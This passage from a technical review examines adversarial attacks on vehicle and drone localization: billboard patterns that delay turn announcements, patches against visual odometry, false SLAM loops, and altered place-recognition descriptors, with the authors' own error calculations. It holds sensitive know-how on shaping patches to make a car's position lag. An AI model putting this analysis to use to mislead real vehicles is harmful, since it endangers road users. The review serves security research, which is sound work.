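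Smoothing does not reduce a persistent shift. The weights add up to one, so if all eight predictions are 20 m too far back, the estimate is also 20 m too far back. A lag that grows by the same amount in each frame also carries over fully to the estimate, because a straight line fits it perfectly. If the growth speeds up, the line falls short of the latest lag, so the estimate lags slightly less than the latest prediction.

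Nor does smoothing delay a sudden shift for long. When a constant bias begins in one frame and continues, the share of it that reaches the estimate is the sum of the weights on the biased frames:

| Biased frames so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bias in the estimate | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

The bias has its full effect after three frames and then overshoots, because the jump affects the line as a change in the car's speed would. A sudden lag of 20 m briefly grows to 25 m. If the bias stops abruptly, for instance when the billboard leaves the view, the estimate catches up within three frames and then runs as much as 5 m ahead of the car. By then the car may already have passed L2.

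### What happened in the simulation

Brand and colleagues tested the pattern on 40 images from the street that leads to junction B. They plotted each estimate as a distance from the junction along the street, which leaves out sideways errors and makes backward shifts easy to tell from forward ones. For almost all images taken within 50 m of the junction, the estimate was well behind the car. The smoothed estimate was about 17 m behind the car when it crossed L1. The navigation module had still not announced the turn when the car crossed L2.

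Their two accounts of the moment the car reached L2 differ slightly. In one, the estimate had not yet reached L1. In the other, the estimate seems to have first crossed L1 just as the car reached L2. The announcement is too late either way, but in the second account the attack barely succeeded, and a slightly smaller lag or a slightly longer region might have let the car make the turn.

With the black, white and random billboards, the estimate entered the approach region early enough for the car to prepare for the turn. Brand and colleagues also compared the estimates obtained with the pattern to those obtained with the black billboard. The pattern estimates began to fall behind about 60 m before the junction, eventually lagging by up to 33 m.

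The 17 m lag is the distance between the estimate and the car, including the clean error. The 33 m is how far the pattern shifted the estimate compared with a black billboard, which does not directly give the estimate's distance from the car. For example, if the estimate with the black billboard was 10 m ahead of the car at that point, the pattern left it 23 m behind. The miss condition depends on the distance from the car, but the shift relative to the black billboard is better evidence that the pattern caused the miss.

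### What the control billboards rule out

The network's inaccuracy before the attack casts doubt on this result. Its mean error without the attack was 30.4 m, which is about as large as the greatest shift the pattern produced and about a hundred times the 0.29 m that Reid and colleagues allow on local streets. An error that large could make a car miss turns without any attack.

In the controls at this junction, with the same network and smoothing, the car received its announcement in time with all three ordinary billboards and missed it only with the computed pattern. Neither the clean error alone nor the presence of a billboard therefore explains the miss. The result with the random billboard also makes it unlikely that any busy, colourful image would have had the same effect.

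But one random billboard is a small sample. With a network this inaccurate, some random patterns might delay the announcement by chance. The conversion tables made new patterns quick to test, and trying several hundred random ones would have shown how often this happens.

The controls also do not show whether the attack would work on a more accurate network, because they only compare billboards on the original one. Moving an estimate by 30 m is easier if the network is often wrong by that much anyway, since images from places 30 m apart evidently produce similar outputs. A network that could reliably tell such places apart might resist the same billboard. It might also be just as vulnerable, because high accuracy on ordinary images does not guarantee stable outputs on images designed to mislead. Settling this would require repeating the experiment with a more accurate network.

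The same goes for other places and conditions. Brand and colleagues attacked one network at one junction, using test images from the street they had designed the pattern for. They did not print the billboard or film it from a car, so the result does not account for the difficulties of a physical patch. The controls went through the same simulator and have the same limits.

### From a late announcement to a missed turn

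The simulation also had no driving module, so Brand and colleagues observed that the announcement came too late but only inferred that the car would drive straight on. The missing module matters less before L2 than after it, because until then the car would follow its lane in either case. Its behavior at the junction depends on how the driving module responds to commands.

The inference fits a design that Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) introduced in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*. They trained a network to drive from camera images by copying human drivers, and gave it commands such as "turn right at the next intersection", which a navigation system could supply. In their simulator, the default command was to follow the road, and each command activated its own part of the network. If such a car never receives the command to turn, it has no instruction to leave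 the street. But the drivers gave a command whenever they approached a junction, so the part of the network for following the road probably had few examples of crossing one, and it is hard to predict how the car would behave there.

Codevilla and colleagues also tested a one-fifth-scale truck on a route with 14 intersections, and it did not always turn even when it received the right command. The version with separate parts for each command missed no turns, but a version that treated the command as one more input missed 11.1% of them. These figures exclude turns the truck missed once but made on a second attempt.

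Some newer driving networks depend even less on commands. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed or falsified the commands given to the Transfuser network on a benchmark of real driving scenes. Its scores hardly changed, and removing the commands even improved them. They conclude that such networks rely too much on the immediate surroundings. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu (2025) found that planning networks ignored more than 30% of commands at intersections when the command differed from what the original driver had done. With a driving module like this, a missing announcement might make little difference. The car might turn anyway if it is in a turning lane, or it might drive straight on despite a timely announcement.

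Tests of a complete system provide some evidence that position errors cause mistimed turns, although the errors did not come from an attack. *WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with legs and wheels that travels along pavements at about walking speed. One network reads the directions from a web map and issues commands such as "cross the road", and a second finds the path for each command in the camera image, much like the division between navigation and driving modules. In a simulation of Zurich's old town, the robot completed 83.3% of its runs with perfect satellite positioning and 63.3% when the position drifted by about 7 m. The drift hardly ever took the robot off the pavement or the crossings. Most failures happened because a command came too early, too late or at the wrong junction.

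The instructions for the first network told it to judge the timing from the camera images, because the distances could be wrong by 10 to 20 m, but it tended to rely more on the stated distance. So a car that can see the junction may not correct a wrong position estimate, even if its designers intended it to. The comparison with a car is limited, because a robot moving at about 1 m/s can turn almost anywhere and has no real equivalent of L2.

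When Patel, Frey and colleagues deliberately dropped a turn command in their robot tests, the simulated robot continued straight on, requested a new route once it was 10 m off the old one, and reached its destination without turning back. Brand and colleagues write that their attack prevents the car from reaching its destination, but their test supports only the missed turn, because their simulated car follows a fixed route. A car that can plan a new route would probably just arrive later, provided that its position estimate recovers once the billboard is out of view.

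If an announcement arrives just after L2, a driving module might also brake hard or attempt a turn that is no longer safe, which would be more dangerous than a detour. Checking this would require a closed-loop test, in which the wrong estimate changes how the car moves and therefore what the camera records next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for such tests on real hardware, citing the stop-sign results of Wang and colleagues.

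## Attacks on visual odometry and relative pose, from 2022 to 2025

The billboard in Brand and colleagues' simulation had to work throughout the approach region. A pattern used against visual odometry can act earlier, because the error it causes remains after the car has passed.

### How the error accumulates

Let $\hat{\mathbf q}_t$ be the estimated movement in step $t$, measured relative to the way the camera is facing, and let $\hat R_{t-1}$ be the heading obtained by adding up all earlier rotations. The estimated position after $n$ steps is

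$$\hat{\mathbf p}_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \hat R_{t-1}\,\hat{\mathbf q}_t$$

An error in one movement shifts every later position estimate by the same amount. An error in one rotation is worse because it turns every later step in the wrong direction, so the position error keeps growing even if the software measures those steps perfectly.

If a pattern made the software underestimate forward motion by 10% while the car drove 170 m, the position estimate would fall 17 m behind, the same lag that Brand and colleagues measured at the start of the approach region. Their localization network would recover within a few frames after the billboard left the camera's view, but odometry would still be 17 m behind a kilometre later. Unless a map or another sensor corrected the position, the car would announce every turn in that kilometre 17 m late.

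However, the lag stops growing when the pattern leaves the camera's view, and a constant lag of 17 m causes a missed turn only if the approach region is shorter than 17 m. At 50 km/h, the pattern would also have to work for 12 seconds, starting when the billboard is still very small in the image. If it worked only over the last 50 m, the software would have to underestimate the motion by 34% to reach the same lag.

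A heading error is a poor way to make the position estimate lag behind the car, because it also moves the estimate sideways. If the heading is wrong by an angle $\theta$ over a distance $d$, the estimate ends up $d(1-\cos\theta)$ behind the car and $d\sin\theta$ to the side. A lag of 17 m over 170 m would require a heading error of about 26°, which would also put the estimate 74 m to the side, probably in another street. An attacker who wants a late turn therefore has to shorten the estimated steps without bending the path much.

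### Altering the pixels of a recorded drive

Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*, tested how easily an attacker can do either. They changed the pixels of recorded images directly rather than placing a pattern in the scene.

Their target, SC-Depth, takes two successive images and outputs six numbers, three for the camera's movement and three for its rotation. It learned to do this without measured positions. A second network estimates how far away each pixel is, and the two outputs together predict how one image would look from the other's position. Training reduces the difference between the predicted image and the real one.

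The test images came from KITTI, a collection of recordings made from a car in the city and on highways. SC-Depth had been trained on sequences 00 to 08, and Chawla and colleagues attacked it on sequences 09 and 10, which have 1,591 and 1,201 test images. Their white-box attack used projected gradient descent. At strength 4, it could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to see.

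Their first attack raised the training error as far as possible without aiming for a particular false motion. Even at strength 16, it multiplied the errors by only about 2.5 to 3.3. Each of the other attacks aimed for a specific false motion, which the researchers created by altering the network's own estimate for each pair of images. "Invert yaw" reverses the left or right turn, "move backwards" reverses the forward motion, and "invert pose" reverses the whole movement and rotation, as if the two images had been swapped. The table gives the average error per step at strength 4 as a multiple of the clean error.

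| Target | Movement error, sequence 09 | Rotation error, sequence 09 | Movement error, sequence 10 | Rotation error, sequence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert yaw | 4.83 | 18.46 | 5.75 | 17.83 |
| Move backwards | 2.16 | 3.65 | 2.30 | 3.16 |
| Invert pose | 1.51 | 8.35 | 3.07 | 7.75 |

Faking a turn was much easier than faking backward motion. At strength 1, "invert yaw" already put loops into the estimated path, while "move backwards" barely changed its shape. This may be because ordinary drives contain many left and right turns but hardly any reversing, so the network has learned to output turns in both directions but almost never a backward step.

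But comparing the 18 with the 2.2 exaggerates the difference, because the two errors have different units and the targets require changes of very different sizes. On a nearly straight road, inverting the yaw changes the output by a fraction of a degree, while reversing the motion changes it by twice the length of the step. Comparing only the movement errors is fairer, and by that measure "invert yaw" did more than twice as much damage as the attack aimed at movement.

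A car can turn late even if its odometry only slightly underestimates its forward motion. At 36 km/h and ten images per second, a car moves 1 m per step. Reversing that step is an error of 2 m, while underestimating it by 10% is an error of only 0.1 m. Judging by Chawla and colleagues' plots, the clean error was roughly 0.1 m per step or less, so the "move backwards" target raised it to at most about a quarter of a metre. The network evidently still estimated forward motion most of the time. An error of that size could cause a substantial lag if it pointed backward, but the averages do not give its direction. Chawla and colleagues did not try a target of slightly shortened steps, which would have tested this directly.

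The attack on forward motion also more than tripled the rotation error. Chawla and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the same features to estimate movement and rotation. The attack's loss measured only movement and so did not constrain rotation, but an attacker could add a term to keep the rotation correct.

Their attack can also change the same image in two different ways, because it computes its changes separately for each pair of images, and every image except the first and last belongs to two pairs. A physical pattern, such as one on a billboard, can't do this, although it can change its own part of the image by far more than 4 levels.

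To test whether the attack works without access to the target network, the researchers ran the images altered for SC-Depth through two other networks. G2S has a similar design but was trained with GPS to output distances in metres, while MT-SfMLearner uses a transformer. The untargeted changes had no noticeable effect on either network. The targeted changes made both estimated paths drift more but left their general shape intact. Drift would be more useful for causing a late turn than a path full of loops, but its direction again matters, and the comparison of the plotted paths does not isolate that direction.

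The altered images raised the error of the network that estimates depth by only 4% at most. Attacks on depth had just as little effect on the motion estimates. An attacker would probably have to attack both networks at once to make both outputs consistent with a false motion.

### A fixed pattern on the side of a building

In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) simulated a drone flying towards a large square, similar to an advertising board, on the side of a building. They computed a single adversarial pattern for the square that had to work in every image along the way.

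For each image they rendered the scene twice, once with a black board ($I^0$) and once with a white one ($I^1$). If $P$ is the pattern, with values between 0 and 1, the attacked image is

$$I^P = I^0 + H(P) * (I^1 - I^0)$$

where $*$ multiplies pixel by pixel. $H$ is a homography, the transformation that gives a flat square the shape it has when seen from a particular position. The two renderings account for the light and the material. If black print appears in the camera image with a brightness of 0.15 and white print with 0.75, a pattern value of 0.5 appears as 0.45, and no pattern can make that spot darker than 0.15 or brighter than 0.75.

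Brand and colleagues used a similar shortcut but searched by trial and error, whereas Nemcovsky and colleagues calculated gradients through the pasting, the odometry network and the adding-up of the steps. The quantity they wanted to maximize was

$$\ell = \Big\lVert \, \mathbf q\Big(\prod_{t=0}^{L-1}\hat\delta_t\Big) - \mathbf q\Big(\prod_{t=0}^{L-1}\delta_t\Big) \Big\rVert$$

Each $\delta_t$ is a matrix that combines the rotation and movement of one step, and the hat marks the network's estimate. Multiplying the matrices chains the steps, and $\mathbf q$ extracts the total movement. The result is the distance between the estimated end of the flight and the true end.

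The search used the sum of this distance over the first step, the first two steps and so on, so that the pattern would work all along the path. A second version also included stretches that begin partway through the flight. Its patterns worked better on flights not used in the search, but the first version did better on the flights that were used.

Like the position term of the pose loss, neither version has a preferred direction. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a later paper on drones, makes the general objection that an attacker who only maximizes the error cannot control the outcome. It proposes attacks with a chosen target instead.

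### Why this attack could not shorten the steps

A single camera can't measure absolute distance from two images. Moving 1 m past a row of buildings produces the same images as moving 2 m past buildings twice as large and twice as far away. Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked TartanVO, an odometry network trained on simulated flights with the scale removed. They supplied it with the true scale of each motion, which they considered reasonable because a vehicle can usually work out the scale from its speed.

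When the true scale is used, each estimated step has the right length, whatever the pattern does to the network. The attack therefore can't cause a late turn in the simplest way, by making the car seem to have driven less far than it has. All of the deviation must come from errors in direction and rotation, and the estimate can fall behind the car only because the estimated path bends.

*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* summarizes the result as a severe effect on the predicted distance travelled, but the percentages in its results are deviations in position divided by the distance travelled, not errors in the distance itself. A deviation of 80% after 10 m puts the estimated end 8 m from the true one. If both paths were straight and 10 m long, the estimated path would point about 47° away from the true one, and its end would be 3.2 m behind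 the true end and 7.3 m to the side.

A car that measures the length of each step with its wheels would have the same protection. A network that estimates distance in metres by itself, as G2S does, might not, but this experiment did not include one.

### What the patch did in simulation and in recorded flights

The simulated data consisted of 100 two-second flights of about 10 m, each giving 60 images. The flights began at ten positions about 50 m from the board, which was 30 m square and covered 22.2% of the image on average. The next table gives the results of the best universal pattern in each test. The clean deviations were calculated from the ratios that Nemcovsky and colleagues report.

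| Test | Distance travelled | Clean deviation | Deviation with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flights used in the search | 10 m | 26% | 80% |
| Simulation, new starting positions | 10 m | 26% | 61% |
| Simulation, closed loop | 45 m | 63% | 71% |
| Recorded flights used in the search | 1.56 m | 15% | 22% |
| Recorded flights, new starting positions | 1.56 m | 15% | 19% |

A pattern computed for a single simulated flight caused an even larger deviation, 103%. The controls are more convincing than those for the 2022 billboard, which included only one random pattern. Nemcovsky and colleagues tested several random patterns and several shuffled copies of their best pattern, with the same colours in a different arrangement. On average, these caused slightly less deviation than a black board, so the effect came from the arrangement, not from the colours or the presence of a bright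 board.

To test new starting positions, the researchers repeatedly left out all flights from one position, computed the pattern on the others, and tested it on the omitted flights. The building and the board stayed the same. The 61% deviation therefore shows that the pattern still works on a somewhat different approach to the same board, but it might not work on another street.

Smaller boards were much less effective. Reducing the board to 22.5 m square, or 10.2% of the image, lowered the deviation on new starting positions to 48%. At 18.75 m square, or 7.5% of the image, the deviation was 31%, only a little above the clean 26%. Even this smallest board has an area of about 350 square metres. To fill the same share of the image, a board 5 m square would have to be about 13 m away, a distance a car covers in about a second at 50 km/h.

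In the closed-loop test, the drone steered towards a target using its own odometry. After 45 m, the odometry estimate was off by about 32 m with the pattern and about 28.5 m without it. With only ten flights and such a large error without the pattern, the extra 3.4 m is weak evidence that the pattern would mislead a vehicle that navigates by odometry. Nemcovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the increase was smaller here because the error was already large, and note that they computed the patterns on 10 m flights and used them on 45 m flights without further adjustment. They call their work possibly the first adversarial attack on a closed-loop control system, although Patel and colleagues had already made a simulated car swerve and crash in 2019.

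The real data came from a small drone in an indoor arena, where a motion capture system recorded its true path. The drone made 48 flights towards a screen 1.92 m wide and 1.24 m high, which covered 8.8% of the image on average. The drone's camera never filmed the pattern itself, because the researchers marked its place with four printed markers and pasted it into the recordings afterwards. According to the supplement by Nemcovsky and colleagues, they used the markers' black and white areas to estimate how dark and bright a printed pattern would appear. This is more careful than simple pasting, but it still leaves out the printing itself and any blur that the camera adds. All flights started within 8.5° of straight ahead of the screen, a much narrower range of angles than a car would cover while driving past a roadside board.

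When flights began from new starting positions, the pattern raised the average deviation from about 23 cm to 30 cm over a 1.56 m flight. This 7 cm increase is consistent with the weak effect that small boards had in the simulation.

### Moving pictures and symmetrical discs

Some odometry software finds distinctive points, such as corners, in each image and calculates the camera's motion from how they shift, without using a neural network. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori attacked such software with a patch whose content moves steadily in one direction. The software assumes that most of the scene is stationary, so points moving across a screen can look like camera motion. The attack caused serious deviations in simulation. It requires a screen instead of a poster. Software that discards points moving differently from the rest of the scene should be harder to fool, at least while the screen fills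 only a small part of the view.

Other attacks target complete visual SLAM systems. *Adversary is on the Road* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents one. Odometry is only one part of a SLAM system, as *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) points out.

Newer networks estimate relative pose from a few photos taken far apart. DUSt3R, for example, takes two images and outputs a 3D point for every pixel. A later step combines many such pairs to work out where the cameras were. These networks matter for cars because some localization systems use one to refine a position after place recognition, as Quemada-Torres and colleagues did with their 3D model.

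In *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) exploited relative pose networks' heavy reliance on the background. They placed objects on a printed disc made of 12 identical wedges. The disc looks the same when turned by 30°, so cameras placed around it at different angles capture almost the same background. A network that relies on the background then estimates that the cameras all face the same way.

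The disc worked to some extent even when its segments were pieces of an ordinary desktop texture. To make it stronger, Ding and colleagues computed a segment using a white-box attack on DUSt3R. They couldn't easily calculate gradients through the step that combines the image pairs, so they worked with the 3D points instead. The direction in which the estimated coordinates increase across the disc depends on how the camera is turned, and the attack made this direction agree between two views.

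For the physical test, they limited the pattern to printable colours and photographed 24 objects on discs with a radius of 15 or 20 cm. Five cameras stood around the disc at distances of 20 to 50 cm. The table gives the share of camera pairs whose relative rotation the network estimated to within 15°.

| Network | Ordinary tabletop | Symmetrical disc, natural texture | Symmetrical disc, computed texture |
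|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R (white-box) | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| MASt3R | 99% | 45% | 6% |
| RayDiffusion | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| RayRegression | 79% | 27% | 10% |
| PoseDiffusion | 64% | 19% | 14% |
| RelPose++ | 57% | 30% | 20% |

The computed disc transferred to all five networks that were not used to design it, and unlike the patterns of Chawla and Nemcovsky, it did so when printed and filmed by real cameras. Its symmetry probably explains much of this, because it makes the views themselves ambiguous instead of exploiting a peculiarity of one network. In a simulated test, DUSt3R estimated 46% of the rotations correctly with a symmetrical disc that had a natural texture, and 59% with a computed pattern that lacked the symmetry.

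Ding and colleagues found that the estimated camera positions also nearly coincided, as if all five photos had come from the same spot. In odometry, that error would make the car seem to move less than it does, which is what would cause a late turn. But the disc's radial symmetry hides changes in viewing angle, and a billboard mostly gets larger in the camera's view as the car approaches, which the symmetry doesn't hide. A roadside board also fills much less of the view than a disc half a metre from the lens.

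## Attacks that make one place look like another, from 2022 to 2026

Attacks on odometry build up a position error step by step. In systems that recognize places, an attacker can instead make the estimated position jump from one place to another by making the two look alike to the software. Researchers call this resemblance perceptual aliasing.

### False loops in visual SLAM

In *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, Xu, Deng and colleagues divide SLAM software into three parts. Tracking estimates the camera's pose in every image by matching points in the image with 3D points on the map. Local mapping uses selected images, called keyframes, to add new points to the map and adjust the poses of neighbouring keyframes. Loop closing searches for an older keyframe that resembles the current one. If it finds one, it treats the car as having returned to that place and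 adjusts all poses and map points to fit.

A simplified calculation shows how much damage a false loop can do. Suppose a car has driven straight on for $m$ steps, each of measured length $d$, when the software wrongly matches the current view to the view at the start. The software looks for a corrected step length $s$ that agrees as well as possible with both the measured steps and the match, so it minimizes

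$$\frac{m(s-d)^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{(ms)^2}{\tau^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the expected error of one step and $\tau$ the expected error of the match. The minimum is at

$$s = \frac{d}{1 + m\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

If the car's path is measured as 100 steps of 1 m, and each step and the match have an expected error of 5 cm, the correction shortens each step to about 1 cm. The 100 m of road shrinks to about 1 m, so the estimated position ends up almost where the drive began. If the car really has returned to its start, the measured steps already end within a few metres of it, and the correction only spreads that gap over the path. Real software also adjusts headings, so it may bend a straight road into a loop instead of shrinking it.

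A false loop can only move the car's estimated position to a place already on the map. On a first drive, the map contains only places the car has already been, so the estimate usually moves back along the route. An attacker needs this backward shift to cause a late turn, but its size depends on which place looks similar enough.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, showed that an attack can make the position estimated by ORB-SLAM2, a widely used SLAM program, jump to a different place. They ran the program with its default settings on city images from the KITTI recordings and chose two places that looked different, a T-junction and a straight road. They copied some objects from the road scene into the junction scene and added patches to both. The program then matched 34 pairs of points between the two views, enough to meet its requirements for a loop. When the car reached the junction,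 the estimated position jumped to the straight road.

A car in that situation would have no reason to turn, because its map shows no junction there. But the jump came only at the junction, and a navigation module would normally have announced the turn by then. The false match would have to happen earlier to prevent the announcement. Xu, Han and colleagues call the result preliminary. It is a single example on altered recordings, and they did not simulate the driving that would follow. In later work, Xu, Deng and colleagues judged patches of this kind too conspicuous to be practical.

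Ikram and colleagues also attacked loop closing in 2022, using one highly textured patch. According to Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, the patch was very effective at creating false loops in ORB-SLAM, whether inserted digitally or placed in the scene. Xu, Deng and colleagues report that it passed all of ORB-SLAM's geometric checks in indoor tests. The patch probably works because the same texture appears in two places and supplies many matching points that fit together geometrically. Ikram and colleagues proposed giving robots a database of attacked images so that they could reject the false loops. This would presumably help only against patches similar to those in the database.

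### Lost tracking, false motion and chosen positions

Three papers from 2025 describe attacks on other parts of SLAM. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* targets GCN-SLAM, which uses a neural network to find the points that ORB-SLAM2 then tracks. The attackers altered images by applying the fast gradient sign method to a separate image classifier, then fed the altered images to GCN-SLAM.

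The results varied greatly between indoor recordings. On one, the program failed to track about 76% of the frames, even when the changes were fairly weak. On another, it tracked every frame at every strength. On a third, it lost at most 0.6% of frames until the strongest setting, where it lost 96%. The paper attributes the second result to small camera movements around desks with many objects on them.

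This attack causes lost tracking, not a false match. The researchers calculated the position error by assuming that the camera stayed at its last tracked pose. In a moving car, a frozen position estimate would fall behind at the car's full speed, which would delay a turn very effectively. But software can report that it has lost tracking, and a competently designed car would then slow down or use another source of position data.

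*Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones* (Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes Phantom Path, an attack on ORB-SLAM3 that projects a high-contrast black-and-white pattern moving steadily in one direction. As in Zhang and Mori's attack on visual odometry, the software attributes the pattern's motion to the camera. In the physical test, a camera stood still 0.8 m from the projected video for 30 seconds, and its estimated position moved by up to 252 m, equivalent to an average speed of about 30 km/h.

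This figure is a poor guide to the effect on a car, because a roadside screen would rarely fill anything like half of the car's view. In a simulated version of the test, the strongest pattern moved the estimate by 81 m when the screen filled 54% of the view, but by only 13 m at 46%, with tracking lost along the way. A second pattern still moved it by 93 m at 46%, so there is no sharp limit on screen size. Ebine and colleagues consider the attack unlikely to work outdoors.

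They also simulated a drone that steered by the false position as it flew towards a screen up to 12 m wide. The pattern made the drone seem too high, so it steered downwards and ended about 70 m below its starting height according to the abstract, or 60 m according to the conclusion. The drone had started on the floor of a warehouse and was meant to fly at 3 m, so the simulation evidently let it pass through the floor, where a real drone would have crashed almost immediately. The test still shows that a false position can steer a vehicle in a chosen direction, which the measurements with a fixed camera could not show.

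Xu, Deng and colleagues tried to control the false position more precisely. Their method, SLAMTricker, first searches a recording of the route for images where many of the map points lie close together, because altering a small part of such a scene affects a large share of them. It then works out which changes would shift the estimated pose, interrupt tracking, damage the map or create a false loop. The attacker needs to know the route and which SLAM program the vehicle uses, but not the program's internal settings.

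The researchers repeated each attack 20 times on four public datasets and tested ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM, a variant designed to ignore moving objects. In one highway scene, hiding part of the view behind a van reduced the map points from 56 to 21. False loops required two similar places, so they were difficult to create in the two indoor datasets. The researchers also caused a false loop on a small robot, which then kept placing itself in the area it had left.

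Xu, Deng and colleagues describe these attacks as controllable, but they counted successes and did not report how close the false position came to the intended one. To create a false loop, the attacker also has to choose a target on the map that already looks somewhat like the place under attack. The search assumes a predictable route, which is reasonable for an attack on one junction because every car that should turn there approaches it along the same street.

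### Altering the description of a place

Place recognition compares images by their descriptors, the lists of numbers that summarize their appearance. Malone and colleagues attacked these descriptors in four ways:

- A flat attack replaces some of the numbers with a single random value.
- A random attack gives each of them its own random value.
- A query-based attack copies numbers from the descriptor of an image the camera took earlier.
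- A reference-based attack copies them from a randomly chosen stored image.

Each attack came in a noise form, which changed numbers scattered throughout the descriptor, and a patch form, which changed a block of them. The researchers applied all four attacks digitally, in feature space, after the network had processed the image, so the patch was not a physical object such as a poster. An attacker would need access to the car's software to change the descriptor this way.

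They tested three networks, AP-GeM, NetVLAD and SALAD, on recordings from a robot in an office building and on a university campus. With 40% of the numbers altered, the flat and random attacks had little effect, and query-based attacks were only as effective or slightly more so. Reference-based attacks often caused large along-track errors, and were more effective in the office, where many corridors already look alike. The noise and patch forms worked about equally well.

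Malone and colleagues explain the weak random attacks by the length of the descriptors. Two long random lists have almost nothing in common, so random numbers add about the same amount to the distance from every stored image and rarely change which one is nearest. A simple calculation extends this to the copied numbers. Let $a$ be the squared distance between the current image and the correct stored image, and $D$ the squared distance between images of unrelated places. If an attacker copies a randomly chosen share $p$ of the numbers from a wrong stored image, the new squared distances are roughly

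$$\text{to the wrong image: } (1-p)D \qquad \text{to the correct image: } (1-p)a + pD$$

The wrong image is therefore nearer when

$$p > \frac{D-a}{2D-a}$$

If the correct stored image matches perfectly ($a=0$), the attacker must replace more than half of the descriptor. If the light or viewpoint has changed and $a$ is $0.3D$, replacing 41% is enough. This agrees well with the measurements, where the error rose sharply once 40 to 50% of the descriptor was altered. It may also explain why copying from an earlier camera image works less well. The copied numbers match the stored image of the wrong place only imperfectly, and if this mismatch is also $a$, the threshold stays at one half.

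The calculation also shows how different these attacks are from putting up a billboard. A billboard changes the pixels in one part of the image, and the network combines them with the rest of the view to produce the descriptor. These experiments did not test whether any printed pattern could make 40% of the descriptor's numbers resemble those of a chosen place.

### Altering the images instead

In a separate study, Malone and colleagues changed the images themselves with the fast gradient sign method. They matched 3,876 images from an overcast drive through Oxford against the same number of stored images from a sunny drive. They computed the changes on the MixVPR network and tested the altered images on MixVPR and three other networks. The last two columns of the table give the share of images whose best match was within 3 m of the true position.

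| Network | Mean error, original | Mean error, altered | Within 3 m, original | Within 3 m, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | 2.86 m | 353.5 m | 86.2% | 24.5% |
| AP-GeM | 50.8 m | 118.0 m | 71.1% | 60.2% |
| NetVLAD | 103.6 m | 338.6 m | 68.0% | 45.6% |
| SALAD | 1.80 m | 2.43 m | 84.8% | 67.9% |

Malone and colleagues describe the study as black-box, which is true of the last three rows, but the attack on MixVPR is white-box because they computed the changes on MixVPR itself. To find the largest possible effect, they also gave the attack the true location of every image, which a real attacker might have to estimate.

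The mean errors on MixVPR and NetVLAD come largely from matches to very distant places. The median errors were 8 m and 3 m, while the largest exceeded 3.7 km. On SALAD, by contrast, the attack roughly doubled the share of images with an error above 3 m, to 32%, but hardly changed the mean error. Even if every other image had been located perfectly, the errors in that 32% could average no more than 8 m, so most of the wrong matches must have been to nearby places.

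Errors of a few metres on the same street could be more likely to cause a late turn than jumps across the city, because they are harder to detect. But the study does not report the direction of these small errors, and errors that fell randomly ahead of and behind the car would not produce a steady lag.

### Detectors that existed only as probabilities

Malone and colleagues also tested how much an attack detector would help. They simulated a detector rather than building one, by randomly flagging attacked images with one probability and unattacked images with another. In the case they emphasize, the detector flags 75% of attacked images and wrongly flags 25% of unattacked ones.

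The robot in this simulation can drive at two speeds. Its path is divided into zones, and in each zone one speed is safer. Each image has a 10% chance of being attacked at the safer speed and a 70% chance at the other. The robot does not know which speed is safer or where the zones begin. After ten alarms, it tries both speeds for ten images each and continues at the one that had fewer alarms. Each attack uses a randomly chosen method and alters 10% to 50% of the descriptor.

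The next table gives the mean along-track error over 100 random arrangements of the zones. The column headings give the shares of correct and false alarms.

| Network and location | No detector | 50% / 50% | 75% / 25% | 95% / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-GeM, office | 0.83 m | 0.84 m | 0.42 m | 0.30 m |
| NetVLAD, office | 1.35 m | 1.40 m | 0.69 m | 0.49 m |
| SALAD, office | 0.60 m | 0.57 m | 0.25 m | 0.16 m |
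| AP-GeM, campus | 1.03 m | 1.01 m | 0.49 m | 0.35 m |
| NetVLAD, campus | 1.44 m | 1.41 m | 0.57 m | 0.35 m |
| SALAD, campus | 0.65 m | 0.67 m | 0.38 m | 0.29 m |

The detector with a 75% correct detection rate and a 25% false alarm rate reduced the mean error by 42 to 60%. Even a detector this mediocre is enough because it flags more images at the more dangerous speed ($0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 60\%$) than at the safer speed ($0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 30\%$). Three out of four alarms at the safer speed are false, but ten images at each speed are still usually enough to tell which speed is better. A detector with a 50% correct detection rate and a 50% false alarm rate flags half of the images at either speed, so it gives the robot no information.

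The benefit therefore depends on the robot having a safer speed to choose. Malone and colleagues use speed to represent any change in how a vehicle operates, such as switching sensors or taking another route. Slowing down doesn't remove a billboard, and a car that only ignored the flagged images would also lose a quarter of its good ones.

The detector hardly changed the median or largest error. The median was already below 0.2 m in most cases, and the largest error on the campus stayed at about 81 m for all three networks. Even with a lower average error, a car could still, on rare occasions, get its position badly wrong at a critical moment.

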